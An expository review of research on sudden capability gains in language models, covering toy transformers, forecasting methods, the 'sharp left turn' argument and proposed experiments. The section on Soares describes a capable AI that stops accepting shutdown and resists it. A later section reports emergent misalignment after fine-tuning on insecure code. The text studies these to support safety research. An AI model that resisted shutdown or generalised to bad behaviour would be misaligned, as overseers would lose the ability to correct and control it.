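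Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they mixed in problems that require calculation. One task was to find the slope of the line through two points. The models saw fewer than 5% of the possible problems in training but reached 60% accuracy on randomly chosen ones, so they had learned a method. That test gave credit only for the correct final answer, which may have made the jump look sharper. Capacity might still partly explain GPT-3's addition scores, since explicit sums are rare in its training text and a smaller model's parameters may have been more useful for other text. No one has tested this in the GPT-3 family.

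The theory makes such jumps predictable in principle, because the threshold share falls as a power law in model size. A developer who found the threshold in several small models could extrapolate it to a large one. The accuracy of a single small model would not help, because accuracy is zero everywhere on one side of the threshold, whether the threshold is near or far.

In practice, the estimates are rough. Gu and colleagues fitted a related power law to 30 published models, linking a model's size to how well known a fact had to be for the model to reproduce it. They then estimated the sizes of proprietary models from the facts those models could reproduce. For GPT-4 they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

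### Thousands of models and no sharp jump

Most reports of jumps with scale come from a few model families. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*, looked for them in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on the same tests. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition of the kind Wei and colleagues described on any of the twelve. Scores varied continuously with size, sometimes in waves. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

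This is good evidence that there is no single parameter count at which language models in general suddenly improve on broad benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about jumps within a family, because the method could smooth them away. Suppose five families each jump from 0% to 80% on a task, at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters. The average over the families rises by 16 points with each doubling, without a sharp transition. Sun and Wang's model allowed for differences between architectures, but models with the same architecture can still differ in their training data. They also fitted smooth curves, which tend to round off any steps.

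The sample was also uneven. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier analysis of 1,186 models from the same leaderboard, reports that about 63% were fine-tuned versions of other models, only 13.5% were plain pretrained models, and 54% used the Llama architecture. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model provide few independent measurements of the effect of scale. Only about 2% of the models had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, so there was little data in the range where GPT-3's addition improved most.

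A more direct test would train a single family of models on the same data with the same method, using closely spaced sizes and many seeds at each size. It would also measure individual skills with a continuous metric. Zhao and colleagues did much of this for toy transformers, but doing the same with large models would be extremely expensive.

### Leaps between frontier models

Scores on some benchmarks have leapt between recent releases of the most advanced models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, although humans can solve every environment in it. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Such leaps can't settle whether abilities jump with scale, because developers change the training data and methods between releases as well as the model's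 size. The test harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its context, can also change. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, so changing the harness alone added 37 points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, a broader measure, has increased linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Like a smooth fall in a model's average loss, this steady rise doesn't rule out sudden gains in individual skills.

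## What a toy transition can stand in for

Alignment researchers worry about what would happen to a large model's safeguards if a sudden gain were big enough.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI system will one day start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its abilities, but not its good behaviour, to carry over to these situations, and calls this the sharp left turn.

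Soares illustrates the idea with a fictional company that trains its systems in video games. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. Its training not to fool itself about bad situations still works, but its training to accept being shut down no longer does.

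His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards what its developers wanted. Staying in operation also helps with almost any aim, so a more capable system has more reason to resist being shut down. He compares this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because they led to more offspring. Once humans could reason about this, they kept the desires but invented condoms.

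In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. He disputes the argument that evolution created human learning, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could, and that AI training will create a similar inner process. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own.

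Suddenness matters less to this worry than its name suggests. Alignment researchers have since split it into three main claims: capabilities will extend to many new domains, alignment methods that used to work will then fail, and people will be unable to intervene. They treat suddenness as optional, because safeguards could also fail during a slow gain if nobody managed to repair them. A sudden gain would leave less time to notice the problem, and abrupt learning in a toy transformer can most easily model this part of the worry.

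### What a stand-in would need

To model the whole worry, a toy transformer would have to gain an ability suddenly, and the gain would have to spread to tasks outside its training. It would also need a constraint from earlier training that could fail. Finally, the gain should have the same cause as gains in large models, or lessons from the toy might not apply to them. This is how four of the best-studied toys compare:

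| Toy transformer | Sudden gain | Spread | Earlier constraint | Cause shared with large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving sums | Yes | New sequences, same task | None | Partly, since changing attention can restore copying in Pythia |
| Labelling handwritten characters | Yes | New characters, same task | None | Yes for copying, unproven for harder skills |
| Modular addition from few examples | Yes | New sums, same task | None | Doubtful, since it needs many passes through the same data |
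| Artificial language | Yes | Two related tasks | None | Unknown |

Of the toy examples, the artificial language of Lubana and colleagues best captures breadth, because learning about verbs soon improved the model's performance on two narrower tasks. But the model was trained on both tasks throughout, whereas Soares worries about skills that nobody trained.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' question-forming models learned the wrong one of two rules that fitted their training data, so they come closer to having an aim that could turn out to be wrong. Soares's argument is similar in that good behaviour in training can also fit more than one aim. However, a grammar model gains nothing by hiding its rule or protecting it from correction.

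The toy models more closely resemble one proposed cause of a sharp left turn. A system might improve steadily at many skills but be unable to use them well until it acquires one missing skill, which makes all the others much more useful at once. The induction circuit is a tiny version of this, since copying a label is of little use until the model can find the right one. The finished circuit can also learn a new pairing from a single sequence without any change to its weights, so it is a very limited example of the inner learning process in the argument that Pope disputes.

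### Arguments for and against using toys

*It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures. If alignment first fails in a weak model, researchers can watch it happen repeatedly at little risk and test remedies. The essay considers a first failure near human-level ability the most dangerous case, because researchers could not safely experiment on such a model or rely on it to solve the problem for them.

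Researchers can repeat a transition in a toy transformer hundreds of times, change one thing and see what happens. They also know what the circuit involved does, so they can block it or build part of it by hand. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports 118 training runs of small language models on a single consumer graphics card.

A toy that kept its constraint probably wouldn't reassure Soares, because he expects systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. A toy that lost its constraint would be hard to interpret too, because the constraint might have failed only because it was crude. Ganguli and colleagues' warning that a harmful ability could be missing from every small model also applies to toys.

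These objections are strong on whether a model's values will survive, but weaker on how a transition works. Soares himself says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Toy circuits add a little to that understanding, and researchers can use them to test ways of detecting a transition before it happens.

### Detecting a circuit before it works

Howe tested whether the formation of a previous-token head could predict when a particular training run would acquire an induction circuit. The experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language. The warning came when a first-layer head reached a fixed score for attending to the previous token, and it was meant to predict a large improvement at copying repeated text.

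That improvement came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before it in every run, by a median of 975 steps, and runs with earlier alarms almost always improved earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best threshold on the training loss, which Howe chose with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of just 50 steps, when the drop was already under way.

Howe also trained models that could not acquire the circuit, ten because they saw no repeated text and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not acquire the circuit. The false alarms stopped when Howe changed the alarm to also require a small improvement in copying. Real text gives a model many reasons to attend to the previous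 token, so a similar alarm in a large language model would need the same kind of test.

The length of the warning depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, made the gap between alarm and event more than twice as long. Halving the number of examples per step did the same. The ratio between the two times was steadier. Across 80 runs,

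time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm came at step 10,000, Howe would therefore predict the improvement at around step 11,900, with a margin of error from step 11,100 to step 13,600. In a final test with a new learning rate, all five runs fell within this margin.

This is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models, and Howe registered the predictions only in a personal public repository. Howe's results on grokking were less encouraging. In one set of runs on algorithmic tasks, some networks that never generalised showed more signs of internal progress than successful networks did before they generalised. No alarm could catch the successes while keeping false alarms to 5%.

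Howe also looked at published checkpoints of larger models and found that previous-token heads formed before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion training tokens and copying had appeared by 21 billion, but nothing was measured in between, so the actual warning could have been much shorter than 20 billion tokens.

Howe says public models cannot be used to test forecasts for individual seeds because there is only one run per configuration, but the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied have ten seeds at each size. Those runs are well suited to testing Howe's method, though checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would limit its precision.

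Another preprint, *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), reports forecasts for Pythia. Its formula, fitted to five models, predicted when an ability would appear in six others with a median error of 5%. This result is less impressive because five of the six were variants of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. A version that needed less computation used a single attention score at step 512 and had a median error of 12.8%. Scores from randomly chosen heads predicted no better than guessing, which suggests that the chosen head's score contained information about the timing.

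Researchers could use the same procedure on a large model by finding a component that forms early, then checking the alarm on runs blocked from ever gaining the ability. They shouldn't expect Howe's ratio of 1.19 or the narrow spread between seeds to carry over. Howe adds that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models usually have a single run and no blocked copies to compare it with.

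### Forecasting from weaker models

A developer deciding whether to build a larger model needs to forecast its abilities before training starts. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make such a forecast from models that still perform at chance. They fine-tune these models, which here means training them further on examples of a single task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models rise above chance, and with more examples, even weaker models can do so.

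Like Du and colleagues, they judge a model's strength by its pretraining loss, L. They describe its score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A says how steep the improvement is. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the starting point:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues estimate k, α and C by fine-tuning weak models on different numbers of examples. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With the invented values k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8, models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples would start to improve at a loss of 2.15, and those fine-tuned on 100 would start at 2.03. The formula would then predict, before any model had reached that loss, that a model with five examples in its prompt will start to improve at a loss of 1.88.

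They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the 7-billion and 13-billion models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then repeated the forecasts with weaker and weaker checkpoints to see how far ahead the method works:

| Benchmark | Compute of the first model above chance, relative to the weakest that could forecast it |
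|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These leads are useful but small. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though a forecast from weaker checkpoints had succeeded. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also correspond to a big difference in model size. In a later forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues found a loss gap of about 0.15 between the 70-billion-parameter model and one with 325 billion parameters.

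That forecast concerned APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2%. Snell and colleagues predicted that improvement would most likely begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

The method predicts where improvement starts but was not designed to predict how high scores will go. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, it might have helped developers with the 6.7-billion-parameter model predict that the next size up, with about twice the compute, would begin to succeed. It would have helped them much less to predict whether the 175-billion-parameter model would score 20% or 80%.

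Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Those smaller models had already started to improve on the tasks, which makes extrapolation much easier. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI never disclosed its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there. If it speeds up the formation of a circuit, their forecasts and Howe's may depend on the same process, and researchers could look for that circuit in the fine-tuned models. In either case, developers can't use a prediction of when an ability will arrive to determine whether an existing constraint will still hold afterwards.

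### A proposed experiment

A toy experiment could test this directly by adding a rule to Gopalani and Hu's moving-sum task. If a sequence begins with a stop marker, the model must output the marker in every position instead of the sums. Gopalani and Hu saw no noticeable plateau when a model only had to repeat its first input, so the model here should learn the rule well before it learns to add. It should have at least two attention heads, because with only one, finding the marker and finding the numbers might interfere with each other.

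At first, the training data would mix ordinary sequences with some marked ones that use only the numbers 1 to 8. Once the model reliably obeyed the marker, but before it left the plateau, the researcher would remove the marked sequences and continue training on ordinary sums until the model mastered them. The model would learn the constraint before the capability, as in Soares's story. On the plateau, the model has almost no correct sums to withhold, so obeying the marker could conflict with what it can do only after it learns to add.

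At each checkpoint, the researcher would test the model on marked sequences, some with familiar small numbers and some with numbers up to 16. The main metric would be the probability of the stop marker, which is continuous.

The experiment would compare three groups of runs:

| Group | Treatment | What happens to addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Ordinary training | Plateau, then a rapid gain |
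| Gradual | The researcher slowly shifts one head's attention towards the right numbers | A steady gain over the same number of steps |
| Blocked | The researcher hides one number of each pair from the attention heads | The model never learns to add |

For the gradual group, the researcher would have to set the attention directly and change it a little at a time, because a constant attention bonus like the one Baherwani and colleagues used would make the model learn almost at once. Lowering the learning rate instead would not work well, because it would slow the loss of the constraint along with everything else. Pilot runs would need to confirm that the gain was gradual.

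The blocked group, modelled on Howe's blocked runs, shows how much the constraint fades simply because the model no longer practises it. The possible results would mean different things:

| Where the constraint fails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sudden group only | The speed of the gain matters |
| Sudden and gradual groups | Learning to add undoes the constraint at either speed |
| All three groups | The model forgets the constraint without practice |
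| No group | This constraint survives this transition |

Failure in both the sudden and gradual groups would fit Soares's argument well, since the argument doesn't depend on speed. A model might also keep following the constraint for small numbers but stop following it for large ones. If it had followed the marker with large numbers before it could add, that would be a small example of capabilities generalising further than a constraint.

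Setting attention by hand might affect the constraint for reasons unrelated to speed. So if only the sudden group failed, the researcher should add runs in which the hand-set attention switches to the right numbers all at once, late in training. If these runs failed too, speed would be a much more convincing explanation.

A good result would be weak evidence about large models, because the stop marker triggers a simple rule about outputs and the toy model has no goal that breaking the rule would serve. The experiment could show that a sudden gain is enough to damage an earlier constraint, but not that a more sophisticated model would keep its values.

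The number of runs depends on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. If the constraint fails in a share p₁ of the runs in one group and p₂ in another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

runs per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure rates in the two groups | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 |
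| 50% and 30% | 91 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |

About 100 seeds per group would be a sensible start. Three seeds, a common number in this field, would be far too few. If the true failure rates were 50% and 20%, the group with the higher rate would have a 35% chance of failing no more often than the other. Zhao and colleagues used more than 100 seeds per size for counting and addition, so this many runs is practical for small transformers.

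### Stand-ins closer to real models

Saved checkpoints of open language models would allow a more realistic version of this experiment. A researcher could take a Pythia checkpoint from just before copying appears, fine-tune it to follow a constraint, and resume training on ordinary text. The transition would come from learning language, but the ability would still be narrow. With ten seeds per size, the experiment could detect only a large effect, such as the constraint failing in 80% of runs instead of 20%.

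The tests should continue after the ability appears. Howe found that one Pythia model with 70 million parameters later lost much of its induction behaviour, as its matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. A constraint could likewise hold through the transition and fail later, or fail briefly and recover.

Partly reinitialised models, like Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models, would allow many more seeds. They keep most of the original model's knowledge, so the ability they regain is more realistic than computing moving sums. But resetting their upper layers might also erase a constraint the model had learned earlier, so a researcher would have to train the constraint after the reset and before the ability returned. The result would describe how a model recovers an ability, which may differ from how it first acquires one.

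In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Safety researchers care most about this kind of behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner et al. (2025) found a sudden transition to it in several model families and sizes. Their fine-tuning method added a very small set of new parameters to the model, and these learned the misaligned behaviour within a short stretch of training.

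The same preprint cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the change in behaviour came well after a peak in the overall size of the gradient. That peak might serve as an early warning, much like Howe's previous-token head. It would need the same test on runs that never become misaligned, because other changes during fine-tuning could also produce one.

Emergent misalignment affects a broader range of behaviour than toy transitions do, and it occurs in real language models, which have safeguards that can fail. But unlike in the sharp left turn, the model doesn't first become much more capable, and the fine-tuning data directly encourage bad behaviour. These experiments can show how quickly alignment breaks down under bad training, but not whether a gain in capability would break it.

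Reinforcement learning after pretraining could come closer to the events Soares describes. Developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks at this stage, and the model may already have learned to refuse certain requests. They could save frequent checkpoints and test its skills and refusals at each one, including on kinds of requests that the rewards never cover. If they also rewarded refusals during the run, they would learn whether continued training can maintain them. To learn whether the model keeps refusing without those rewards, they would have to reward only task success and compare the results with a run that produced no large gain in skill.
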